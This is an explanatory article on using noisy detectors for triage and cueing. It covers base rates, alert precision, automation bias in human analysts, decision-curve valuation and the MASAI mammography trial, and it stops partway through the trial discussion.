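# Using noisy detectors for triage and cueing: decision value and automation bias in analysts

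## Base rates, false alerts and the analyst's two kinds of error

A detector is any system that scores or flags cases as possibly containing something a person is looking for. Examples include intrusion-detection software on a company network, a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, a face-recognition camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist, and a walk-through metal detector at an airport. Some detectors use artificial intelligence and many do not. All of them flag some harmless cases and miss some real ones, and a noisy detector makes many such mistakes. Organisations that use a noisy detector therefore usually have a person check its output. That person, here called an analyst, may be a radiologist, a fraud investigator or a soldier reading aerial images.

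In much of this work, most alerts are false. A detector like that can still be useful, because an alert with a nineteen in twenty chance of being wrong may still mark one of the best places to look. But analysts don't always use alerts well. They accept alerts they should have questioned, dismiss alerts that were right, and overlook things because no alert came. Describing how often these errors happen, and how much they matter, requires a few measures that are simple to define but easy to confuse.

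### The measures, in one example

Suppose a security team receives 10,000 emails a week from outside the company, and 50 of them carry a malicious attachment. The base rate, which is the share of cases that actually contain what the team is looking for, is 0.5%.

The team's detector gives each email a score and flags every email that scores above a chosen threshold. At the current threshold, it flags 45 of the 50 malicious emails, so its detection rate, the share of real cases it flags, is 90%. Medical writers call this rate sensitivity, and machine-learning writers call it recall. The detector also flags 995 of the 9,950 harmless emails, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 10%.

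| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The analyst sees only the top row, without the labels. Of the 1,040 alerts, 45 are true and 995 are false alerts, meaning alerts on harmless cases. Alert precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 45 divided by 1,040, or 4.3%, which is about one in 23. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.

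Although most flagged emails are harmless, a flagged email is almost nine times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, which has a 1 in 200 chance. An analyst who reads the 1,040 flagged emails will come across 45 malicious ones, while 1,040 emails drawn at random would contain about five. The 8,960 unflagged emails include the remaining 5 malicious ones, or roughly 1 in 1,800. The share of unflagged emails that are safe, 99.94%, is less impressive than it sounds because 99.5% of all the emails are safe. The detector also misses a tenth of the malicious emails.

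Overall accuracy, the share of cases that the detector gets right, is close to useless when the base rate is low. The email detector is right about 90% of the time, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time. Meteorologists have known about this problem since the 1880s because of tornado forecasts that Finley published in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching example from an Australian weather-research centre, reports that 28 of his 100 forecasts of a tornado came true and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado were wrong. Finley was therefore right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornado". That method would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley forecast correctly. A tornado was also about fifteen times more likely than average at the places and times he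 warned about.

### Why rare events make most alerts false

Even a good detector can have a precision as low as 4.3% when the events it detects are rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains why, using devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers could already build such devices with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate. But nearly all driving situations are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones. The probability of a collision given an alarm can therefore be quite low.

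The argument is arithmetic, and it applies to anything rare. In general:

alert precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the detector is run, the odds that an email is malicious are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alert multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90% over 10%, or 9. The odds after an alert are therefore 9 to 199, which is again a probability of 4.3%. A better detector would raise the factor of 9, but it would not change the starting odds of 1 to 199, which depend on how much of the incoming email is malicious.

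The formula also shows which improvements would help. If the email detector caught every malicious email instead of nine in ten, precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 8.3%. For half of all alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.45%, with no drop in the detection rate. Alternatively, the team could run the same detector on emails that contain a higher share of malicious ones. If one in ten were malicious, precision would be 50%.

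Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had made the same observation about automated warnings in general: the share of true warnings is often low, even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because the dangerous condition is so rare.

A weak detector can still produce mostly true alerts when real cases are common. In a laboratory study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots an alert that was meant to sound when another aircraft would pass within three miles. In one run of their first experiment, 46 of 80 aircraft were on such a course. The alert caught 36 of the 46 and also went off for 10 of the 34 harmless aircraft. This is a much weaker detector than the one in the email example. A standard measure is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the average score of real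 cases and the average score of harmless ones, in units of their spread. The cockpit alert had a d′ of 1.33, and the email detector's would be about 2.6 if its scores follow the usual bell curves. Yet 78% of the cockpit alerts were true, because more than half of the aircraft were a real danger. With the same detection and false-positive rates on the email stream, the cockpit alert would find about 39 malicious emails and raise some 2,900 false alerts, a precision of 1.3%.

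In their second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert's threshold. Misses fell from 10 to 4 and false alerts rose from 10 to 16, so the total number of errors stayed at 20 in 80. Moving a threshold generally reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without changing how well the detector can tell the two kinds of case apart.

| | Base rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Alert precision | Flagged case compared with average case |
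|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email example | 0.5% | 90% | 10% | 4.3% | 8.7 times likelier to be real |
| Tornado forecasts of 1884, from CAWCR | 1.8% | 55% | 2.6% | 28% | 15 times |
| Wickens and Colcombe, higher threshold | 58% | 78% | 29% | 78% | 1.4 times |
| Wickens and Colcombe, lower threshold | 58% | 91% | 47% | 72% | 1.3 times |

The last two columns rank the cockpit and email alerts in opposite order. The cockpit alerts were usually true but added little to what a pilot could have guessed from the base rate, whereas the email alerts are usually false but narrow the search a great deal. Base rates also matter when interpreting experiments on human behaviour. Experimenters need enough real cases to measure anything in a session of an hour or two, so they tend to make them common. A participant who meets a real threat every other time is learning to use a different kind of detector from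 the analyst who meets one in 23 alerts. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

Many papers report a "false alarm rate", but the phrase has two meanings. Some authors mean the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, which is the false-positive rate. Others mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 100% minus alert precision. In the email example the first figure is 10% and the second is 95.7%. For Finley's tornado forecasts they are 2.6% and 72%.

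Even careful researchers confuse the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases flagged, with the false alarm ratio, the share of alerts that are false. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that no tornado followed about three warnings in four. In a 2009 corrigendum, they corrected the term to "false alarm ratio". They had also reviewed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found 26 articles that used the terms, 10 of them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They suggested calling the rate "probability of false detection" and the ratio "probability of false alarm".

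This is unlikely to help outside meteorology. In the cockpit study, the column headed p(FA), naturally read as "probability of false alarm", gives the share of harmless aircraft that were flagged. The same study's introduction uses "false alarm rate" for something that rises when the base rate is low. That can only be the share of alerts that are false, because the false-positive rate does not depend on how common real cases are.

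Readers can tell which error rate a study reports by checking the denominator. The false-positive rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of harmless cases. Dividing by the total number of alerts instead gives the complement of precision. Neither figure means much without the detection rate. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, from a training programme for weather forecasters, warns that a forecaster can improve the false alarm ratio simply by forecasting the event less often, but will then miss more of them.

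### What an organisation can do with the flags

An organisation can use the same flags for triage, cueing or automatic clearing. Triage means using the detector to decide which cases an analyst examines first, or more thoroughly. Cueing means using it to point the analyst to a particular place or item, such as a spot on an X-ray. Automatic clearing means closing cases without human review when the detector classifies them as harmless.

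In the email example, a team that does triage reads the 1,040 flagged emails first, then as many of the other 8,960 as time allows. A team that automatically clears unflagged emails never opens those 8,960 and accepts that about five malicious emails a week will get through. The detector misses the same emails in both cases, but the triage team may still catch some of them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is giving a detector's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it similarly, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even against contradictory information. Following a detector is not in itself a bias, so judging whether an analyst relies on it too heavily requires knowing how much weight its output deserves. For a fresh alert in the email example, the right starting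 point is a 4.3% chance that the email is malicious. An analyst who treats the alert as near-proof gives it far too much weight, while one who ignores it and stays at the 0.5% base rate gives it too little.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied the problem for NASA together with Kathleen Mosier, sorted its consequences into two kinds of error. In Skitka, in *Automation*|

An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

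A spell-checker can lead a writer into both kinds of error. Suppose the writer copies a client's surname correctly from a business card, and the spell-checker underlines it and suggests a more common name. If the writer accepts the change with the card still on the desk, that is a commission error, which means acting on a false alert that the available evidence contradicts. An omission error means missing a real case because the detector did not flag it, as when the same writer types "form" for "from", sees no underline, and sends the letter.

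Both definitions apply only when the analyst had access to evidence contradicting the detector. An analyst who acts on a false alert with nothing else to go on has been unlucky, and the fault lies with the detector or with whoever asked for a decision on so little evidence. The definitions cover both the analyst who never looked at the contradicting evidence and the one who looked and still followed the detector. Skitka ran separate studies to distinguish these cases because they call for different remedies.

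An omission error is a miss that happens because the aid stayed silent. That cause is hard to establish, since people also miss things without a detector. Establishing it requires knowing how often people catch the same case unaided, so Skitka gave identical events to a group with the aid and a group without it.

### Compliance and reliance

Errors of commission and omission sometimes grow out of two ordinary behaviours, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the detector alerts, such as leaving the house when the smoke alarm sounds. Reliance is assuming that all is well when the detector is silent, such as going to bed without checking the kitchen because the alarm is quiet. Joachim Meyer tentatively suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), based on an experiment, and then built a general analysis around it in *Conceptual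 issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

Compliance and reliance are both sensible with a decent smoke alarm. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reserve "over-compliance" for accepting every suggestion without confirming it, and "over-reliance" for ceasing to watch because no alarm has come. They like these terms because they describe behaviour an observer can see, whereas trust has to be inferred and is a poor guide to what people do. People have told researchers that they trust a machine highly and then chosen to do the job by hand.

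An analyst can comply with an alert by opening the flagged email to inspect it or by deleting it unread. At a precision of 4.3%, inspecting each flagged email may be a good use of a minute, but deleting them all unread would destroy 995 harmless emails a week.

Compliance and reliance should be kept apart because false alerts reduce compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect), while misses reduce reliance. Designers usually set the threshold low because they consider a miss worse than a false alert, and Wickens and Colcombe describe the likely result as high reliance and low compliance. The email analyst is in this position. The detector has been right about 99.94% of unflagged emails and 4.3% of flagged ones, so the analyst learns to stop worrying about unflagged emails and to expect nothing from flagged ones.

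An analyst who dismisses a true alert misses a real case by giving the alert too little weight. This differs from an omission error, because the detector did flag the case, and from automation bias, in which the analyst gives the detector too much weight. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect of an automated aid "disuse". They named false alarms as a common cause, and traced many of those to designers who had set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

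## Deciding whether a detector with many false alerts is worth using

The email team needs to know more than the detector's alert precision of 4.3% to decide whether to keep it. The false alerts hardly matter if an analyst can check each one quickly and a real attack would do serious damage, but they matter a great deal if each check takes a day. The team has to put a value on each possible outcome of an alert, then compare the total with what it could achieve without the detector.

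### Pricing what follows an alert

Suppose an analyst reviews every flagged email, and each review costs $5 in working time. The analyst recognises 90% of the malicious emails and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alerts. Whenever the analyst confirms an alert, the team deletes the email and locks the recipient's account until a technician has checked the computer. This saves the company $1,000 on average if the email is malicious, but wastes $500, mostly in lost work, if it is harmless. These five figures are invented, and a real team would need its own value for each.

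| The flagged email is | The analyst | Emails a week | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | confirms the alert | 40.5 | $1,000 | $40,500 |
| Malicious | dismisses it | 4.5 | $0 | $0 |
| Harmless | confirms the alert | 19.9 | −$500 | −$9,950 |
| Harmless | dismisses it | 975.1 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost of 1,040 reviews | | | −$5 | −$5,200 |
| Result | | | | $25,350 |

A dismissed malicious email is given a value of zero, even though it goes on to do damage, because the values in the table are differences from what would have happened if the team had done nothing, and the email would have got through then too. The calculation already includes the damage as the $1,000 that the team fails to save, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

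A team can also assign a loss to every outcome, as long as it then uses the differences between them. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in arbitrary units. The loss is 95 for a missed disease, 5 for an unneeded intervention, and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. A disease that doctors detect and treat still has a loss of 15, because treatment is a burden and some patients die or become severely ill anyway. Detection therefore reduces the loss by 80, from 95 to 15. Teams that credit a detection with preventing the full damage of a successful attack overestimate the detector's value.

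### What the team could do instead

A gain of $25,350 a week is meaningful only when compared with the alternatives. The team could instead ignore email attacks, review every email, review 1,040 emails picked at random, or act on every alert without reviewing it.

| Policy | Reviews | Malicious emails acted on | Harmless emails acted on | Result a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
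| Act on every alert | 0 | 45 | 995 | −$452,500 |
| Review every email | 10,000 | 45 | 199 | −$104,500 |
| Review 1,040 random emails | 1,040 | 4.7 | 20.7 | −$10,868 |
| Review the 1,040 flagged emails | 1,040 | 40.5 | 19.9 | $25,350 |

The team loses about $452,500 a week if it acts on all 1,040 alerts without checking them, and gains about $25,350 a week if it checks them first. Checking misses 4.5 of the 45 malicious emails but prevents 975 wrongful lockouts.

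Comparing the flagged emails with a random sample shows how much the detector contributes. Working the same hours with the same skill, the analyst finds about 5 malicious emails in the random sample and 40.5 among the flagged ones. Without this comparison, a team could easily credit the detector with finds that any extra reviewing would have produced.

Many organisations already use a simple method, such as a blocklist or an older scoring rule, and a new detector's value depends on how much it improves on that method. A detector can beat random review by a wide margin and still add little. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, describes a comparison on a large national database in which the new models had only a modest advantage over the established risk score once the consequences of decisions were counted. For most published models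 in that field, the review found no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

The email team should also consider how wrong its five figures could be. The gain disappears if a wrongful lockout costs about $1,770 instead of $500, or if the analyst wrongly confirms 7.1% of the false alerts instead of 2%. The analyst's misses matter less here, because an analyst who recognised only 34% of the flagged malicious emails would still break even. The 2% therefore deserves the closest scrutiny, especially because a harmless email that the detector flagged may look suspicious to a person too. A later section covers how often real reviewers make such mistakes.

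### The break-even probability

The totals above apply to one detector at one threshold. A more general approach is to calculate the lowest probability of an email being malicious that would justify a $5 review.

Let p be the probability that the email is malicious. If it is, the analyst recognises it nine times in ten, so the review saves $900 on average. If it is harmless, the analyst wrongly confirms it one time in fifty, which costs $10 on average. The review itself always costs $5. Altogether:

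value of a review = 900p − 10(1 − p) − 5 = 910p − 15

This is zero when p is 15 ÷ 910, or 1.65%, which is about one in 61. That is the break-even probability, the chance of being real above which a case is worth reviewing. In general:

break-even probability = (c + fH) ÷ (dV + fH)

Here c is the cost of a review, V is the value of a find, H is the cost of a wrongful action, d is the share of real cases the analyst recognises, and f is the share of harmless cases the analyst wrongly confirms.

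Reviewing a harmless email loses $15 on average, and reviewing a malicious one gains $895. The break-even probability is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 15 ÷ (15 + 895). *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same expression for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, where the loss is the harm of treating a healthy person.

A flagged email has a 4.3% chance of being malicious, well above the 1.65% at which a review breaks even, and reviewing one earns the team about $24 on average. An unflagged email has about a 0.06% chance, and reviewing one loses about $14.50 on average. The detector is useful because it sorts the emails into a group worth reviewing and a group that isn't.

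The gap between the detector's 4.3% precision and the 1.65% break-even probability is also a safety margin. With the same 45 true alerts, the detector could raise up to 2,685 false alerts a week, instead of 995, before reviewing alerts was no longer worthwhile. Precision would also drop below the break-even probability if the number of malicious emails fell from 50 a week to 18, even if the detector and the analyst performed as well as before.

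### Why no minimum precision suits every use

No rule of thumb, such as requiring at least half of all alerts to be true, can hold generally. The formula contains only the prices and the quality of the human check, which differ enormously from one use to another.

If stopping a malicious email were worth $100,000 because it could carry ransomware, the break-even probability would fall to about one in 6,000. Roughly one in 1,800 unflagged emails is malicious, so the team should then review those too. If instead each review required a $200 forensic examination and finding a malicious email were still worth $1,000, the break-even probability would rise to 23%, and reviewing the detector's alerts would waste money.

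Thresholds for acting also vary widely in medicine. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

Thresholds can differ widely even for one disease and one test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a South African study by Boyles and colleagues, which showed clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and varying probabilities of tuberculosis and asked whether they would test, treat or do neither. From the answers, the researchers worked out the lowest probability of tuberculosis at which a rapid molecular test would be worth doing. It was 8.2% for a hospital patient in a stable condition and 0.08% for an unstable patient,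 who could die if the diagnosis were missed. An alert from a detector with the email detector's 4.3% precision would therefore justify testing the unstable patient but not the stable one.

### Acting, checking or leaving alone

Pauker and Kassirer applied this kind of calculation to medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A physician who suspects a disease can treat it at once, order a test first, or do nothing. The physician should do nothing if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

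The email team faces the same kind of decision. Locking the account corresponds to treatment, and the analyst's review corresponds to the test. The detector's alert comes earlier and provides the starting probability for the calculation.

The testing threshold is the 1.65% derived above. The other threshold is the probability above which an immediate lockout is worth more than a review. A lockout is worth 1,000p − 500(1 − p), or 1,500p − 500, and a review is worth 910p − 15, so the two are equal when p is 485 ÷ 590, or 82%. The team should therefore leave an email alone if the chance that it is malicious is below 1.65%, review it if the chance is between 1.65% and 82%, and lock the account immediately if the chance is higher.

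If the team had no analyst and could only lock the account or do nothing, it should lock the account whenever 1,500p − 500 is above zero, which happens when p is above about 33%. Adding the option of a $5 review lowers the probability at which an alert becomes useful twentyfold, from 33% to 1.65%. That difference is the main reason to use noisy detectors. An alert from a detector with 4.3% precision is worth a $5 review, even though it is far too unreliable to justify locking the account on its own.

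Published versions of these formulas sometimes leave out the cost of the test itself. De Rooij and colleagues leave it out, and their formulas would put the email team's testing threshold at 1.1%. They warn that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing when the probability only just exceeds the calculated threshold. In the email example, that warning applies to every email with a probability between 1.1% and 1.65%.

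### When people disagree about the prices

One objection is that the prices are guesses. Nobody knows what a prevented attack would have cost, and the head of security will probably give a higher figure than the head of sales, whose staff keep getting locked out of their accounts.

Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), found a way to evaluate a detector without first settling such disputes. They were comparing models that predict how far a prostate cancer has spread. They reasoned that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment reflects how the patient weighs an unnecessary treatment against a missed disease, so the analyst can vary that one probability over a range instead of collecting a value for every outcome.

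For each break-even probability p, the method calculates the detector's net benefit:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ all cases) − (false alerts ÷ all cases) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Written with the rates from the previous section, the same formula is:

net benefit = detection rate × base rate − false-positive rate × (1 − base rate) × p ÷ (1 − p)

The last factor is the weight of a false alert relative to a true one. At a break-even probability of 10%, it is one ninth, so nine false alerts cancel one true alert. A decision curve plots net benefit against p, with further lines for treating everyone and treating no one. "Treating" can mean any step that follows an alert. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explicitly includes further diagnostic work, so a review by an analyst counts.

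At the email team's 1.65%, about 60 false alerts cancel one true alert. The detector's 995 false alerts therefore cancel 16.7 of its 45 true ones, which leaves a net benefit of 28.3 true alerts per 10,000 emails. Each is worth $895, and 28.3 times $895 is the familiar $25,350. Other break-even probabilities give these results:

| Break-even probability | False alerts that cancel one true alert | Net benefit of reviewing flagged emails | Net benefit of reviewing all emails |
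|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 44.5 | 45.0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 1.65% | 60 | 28.3 | −116.8 |
| 4% | 24 | 3.5 | −364.6 |
| 5% | 19 | −7.4 | −473.7 |

Net benefit here is in true alerts per 10,000 emails, and reviewing nothing always scores zero. Reviewing only the flagged emails is better than reviewing all or none when the break-even probability is between 0.056%, the share of unflagged emails that are malicious, and 4.3%, the alert precision. Below that range, unflagged emails are worth reviewing too, and above it, no emails are worth reviewing.

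With the other prices unchanged, the flagged emails are the right ones to review if a find is worth between about $374 and $29,900. A manager who values a find at $500 and a colleague who values it at $5,000 should therefore want the same policy, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If someone seriously argued for $200, the team would have to resolve the disagreement because it would affect the decision.

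*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applies this to data from 740 men whose doctors had recommended a biopsy because of a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. The biopsies found cancer in 192 of them. Biopsying only the men whom a statistical model rated as high-risk would have been better than biopsying everyone once the break-even probability reached about 10%, and better than biopsying no one up to about 90%. The researchers argued that few men would insist on a 50% chance of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, since that would mean regarding an unnecessary biopsy as just as bad as a missed cancer. They put the plausible range at 10% to 40%, and using the model was the best of the three options throughout that range.

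Someone still has to choose the range. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends asking about common practice. A practical way to ask is how many cases someone would be willing to check to find a real one. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor has a break-even probability of 10% and regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

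The probability at which people say they would act can be far from the one their other judgements imply. De Rooij and colleagues report that health workers in Rwanda, when asked how probable tuberculosis should be before treatment starts, gave an answer of 52.5%. A calculation from the same workers' estimates of the harms gave 2.8%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh the corresponding figures were 25% and 2.9%. One explanation is that clinicians seem to regret a death caused by their own treatment more than a death they failed to prevent. Adding cost and regret to the Rwandan calculation raised the result to 11.9%, still far below the workers' intuitive answer.

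It isn't clear whether to use the intuitive figure or the calculated one. The intuitive figure may reflect real concerns that the calculation leaves out, such as pressure on a clinic with few resources, or it may just be a number that sounds careful. A manager who demands that half of all alerts be true should at least understand that this implies the harm of reviewing one harmless email equals the benefit of reviewing one malicious email.

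Decision curves can also mislead if the data are flawed. A model will look too good if its developers test it on the same cases they used to build it. In the 2008 paper, Vickers and colleagues describe a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. The model has no predictive value, but it will typically appear to separate sick from healthy patients moderately well. For the same reason, a vendor's figures for a detector deserve suspicion until someone has checked them on new cases.

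*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) examined 32 performance measures and, despite such limits, lists a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, among the few that every study should report. In cardiac surgery, however, the review mentioned earlier found that decision curves were still uncommon.

### Costs that fall on the people flagged

The calculation so far has counted only the harm false alerts do to the company, but many of them harm someone else more. When police stop a man because a camera wrongly matched his face to a watchlist, he loses time and perhaps dignity, even if they let him go after a minute. A woman who returns to hospital because of a mark on her mammogram may spend a frightening week before she learns that the mark is harmless.

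A team can include such harms in the calculation as dollar amounts. Some harms come from the review itself and affect everyone the detector wrongly flags, including those the analyst then clears. In the email example, suppose that review delays each of the 995 harmless messages flagged each week. If the average delay costs the recipient more than about $25, the whole gain disappears. A calculation that includes only the 20 wrongful lockouts would miss this loss.

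Putting a dollar value on the harm doesn't fully answer the objection, however, because the total lets a dollar gained by the company offset a dollar lost by someone else. This is easiest to accept when the people who may be harmed are also the people who may benefit. A man who has an unnecessary biopsy, for example, also had a chance of learning about a cancer in time. An innocent passer-by whom a camera flags gets little in return beyond a share in general public safety, and if the camera's mistakes fall mainly on one group, that group bears most of the harm for a benefit everyone shares.

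An organisation can respond by setting a limit that applies whatever the gain, such as locking no more than ten innocent people out of their accounts each week. The email team's arrangement locks out twice that many, so the team would need a stricter review or a higher alert threshold, even if the change reduced its total gain. The organisation can also calculate the harm from false alerts separately for each affected group, since using a single break-even probability means assuming that a false alert harms everyone equally.

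### What else the analyst could be doing

Organisations also tend to understate the cost of review time. The $5 in the example is roughly what the company pays the analyst for that time, but the figure should reflect what the analyst would otherwise have achieved. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that a cost in Pauker and Kassirer's approach may be financial, psychological or social, or may be a forgone opportunity.

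Before review costs, the email team gains $30,550 a week from 1,040 alerts, or about $29 per alert. Reviewing alerts is therefore a good use of the analyst's time unless the same few minutes could produce more than $29 elsewhere, perhaps in fixing the weaknesses that let attackers in. In that case, the team should do the other work first, even though the detector is profitable at $5 a review.

A shortage of analysts has a similar effect. If the team can review only 500 alerts a week and picks them at random, its gain falls to about $12,200. A calculation that assumes analysts review every alert therefore overstates the detector's value when some alerts go unread.

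### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The best-known argument against noisy detectors in computer security uses the same arithmetic but reaches a much stricter standard. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten each and assumed that two of those events were real intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

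As in the email example, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, that rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector would raise 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so its precision would be about 2%.

Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits what intrusion detection can achieve, and that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000. In the published tests he compared, several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times that limit, though a few came close to meeting it. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log records without a matching rise in intrusions.

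The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish the requirement by itself. A precision of 2% is above the email team's break-even probability. If an officer reviewed all 102 alarms with the email analyst's skill and at the same prices, the net gain would be $290 a day. A network intrusion probably does more damage than one bad email. If stopping one were worth $10,000, the gain would be about $16,500 a day.

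The strict standard comes from an assumption about the person who checks the alarms. Axelsson believed that if precision was low, the security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. He thought that at 2% precision nobody would care when the alarm went off. He even regarded 100 alarms a day as intolerable if half of them were false. On the cost calculation, those alarms would be well worth checking, since they would expose 50 intrusions.

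*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that frequent false alerts create. Acting on every alert wastes resources, but ignoring them all makes the system useless. A quick human check avoids both problems, provided that the person keeps checking properly when nearly every alert turns out to be false.

How reliably the officer must recognise true alarms depends on the value of stopping an intrusion. With 100 false alarms and two true ones a day, and the other costs as before, the officer has to recognise at least 76% of the true alarms if stopping an intrusion is worth $1,000, but 8% is enough if it is worth $10,000. At $1,000, a modest loss of attention means the detector is not worth using. At $10,000, it remains worth using unless the officer comes close to the complete disregard of alarms that Axelsson predicted. Axelsson based this prediction on studies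 of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships, and acknowledged that nobody had yet tested it in intrusion detection.

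## Choosing the detector's role: ranking, cueing or clearing cases

The email team's gain of $25,350 a week came from automatic clearing, in which the analyst opens the 1,040 flagged emails and never opens the other 8,960. The same flags could instead set the analyst's reading order, point to a suspicious link inside an email, or serve as a second opinion. The detector would be equally accurate in every role, but people would see different cases and so catch different mistakes.

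### Four roles for the same flags

Ranking is a form of triage in which the analyst starts at the highest score and works down until time runs out. A malicious email with a low score may still be reviewed, but late. A false alert takes up a few minutes and delays everything below it. In a variant common in screening, analysts examine high-scoring cases more thoroughly rather than earlier.

When the detector marks suspicious places, the analyst opens every email and sees the doubtful link or attachment highlighted. The analyst can still catch what the detector missed, because the whole email is on the screen. But the analyst still has to review every email. Opening all 10,000 costs the email team $50,000 a week, which is as much as it would save by stopping all 50 malicious ones. The team would therefore break even at best, unless the marks also made each review quicker.

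An independent second reader judges every email without influencing the analyst, and a third person settles disagreements through arbitration. A false alert usually leads to arbitration. If mistakes were unrelated, two human analysts with the skill assumed earlier would disagree about some 400 emails a week, while an analyst and the detector would disagree about some 1,160, because the detector flags 10% of harmless emails and the analyst only 2%.

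With automatic clearing, a false alert adds no work compared with reading everything, since the analyst would have opened that email anyway. If the detector misses a malicious email, no analyst reviews it, so the team learns of the miss only if the damage comes to light.

| Role | Cases a person sees | Can a person catch a detector miss? | Cost of a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | All, or as many as time allows | Yes, if the analyst gets that far in time | Delay for other cases, or an unneeded thorough review |
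| Marking | All | Yes, if the analyst looks beyond the marks | A second look, and sometimes a wrongful action |
| Second reader | All, at least once | Yes, if the human reader flags the case | An arbitration, and sometimes a wrongful action |
| Automatic clearing | Only flagged cases | No | A review that the detector failed to save |

### MASAI: ranking and marking together

Breast screening is a good setting for comparing these roles because researchers have tested similar software in all of them. In the United States, one person usually reads each mammogram. Elsewhere, two people usually do, and a panel settles disagreements and sometimes reviews every suspected cancer, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains. If the readers still suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. Most mammograms are normal,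 so double reading uses a lot of scarce expert time on healthy women.

The largest randomised test of AI in this work is MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) analysed 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Of these, 53,043 had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

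In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings. It therefore had two of the four roles at once, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

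*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had a single reading. That means roughly 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a cut of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a measured reduction of 44%. This is close to the 50% maximum for a programme that normally reads every mammogram twice and keeps one human reading for every woman.

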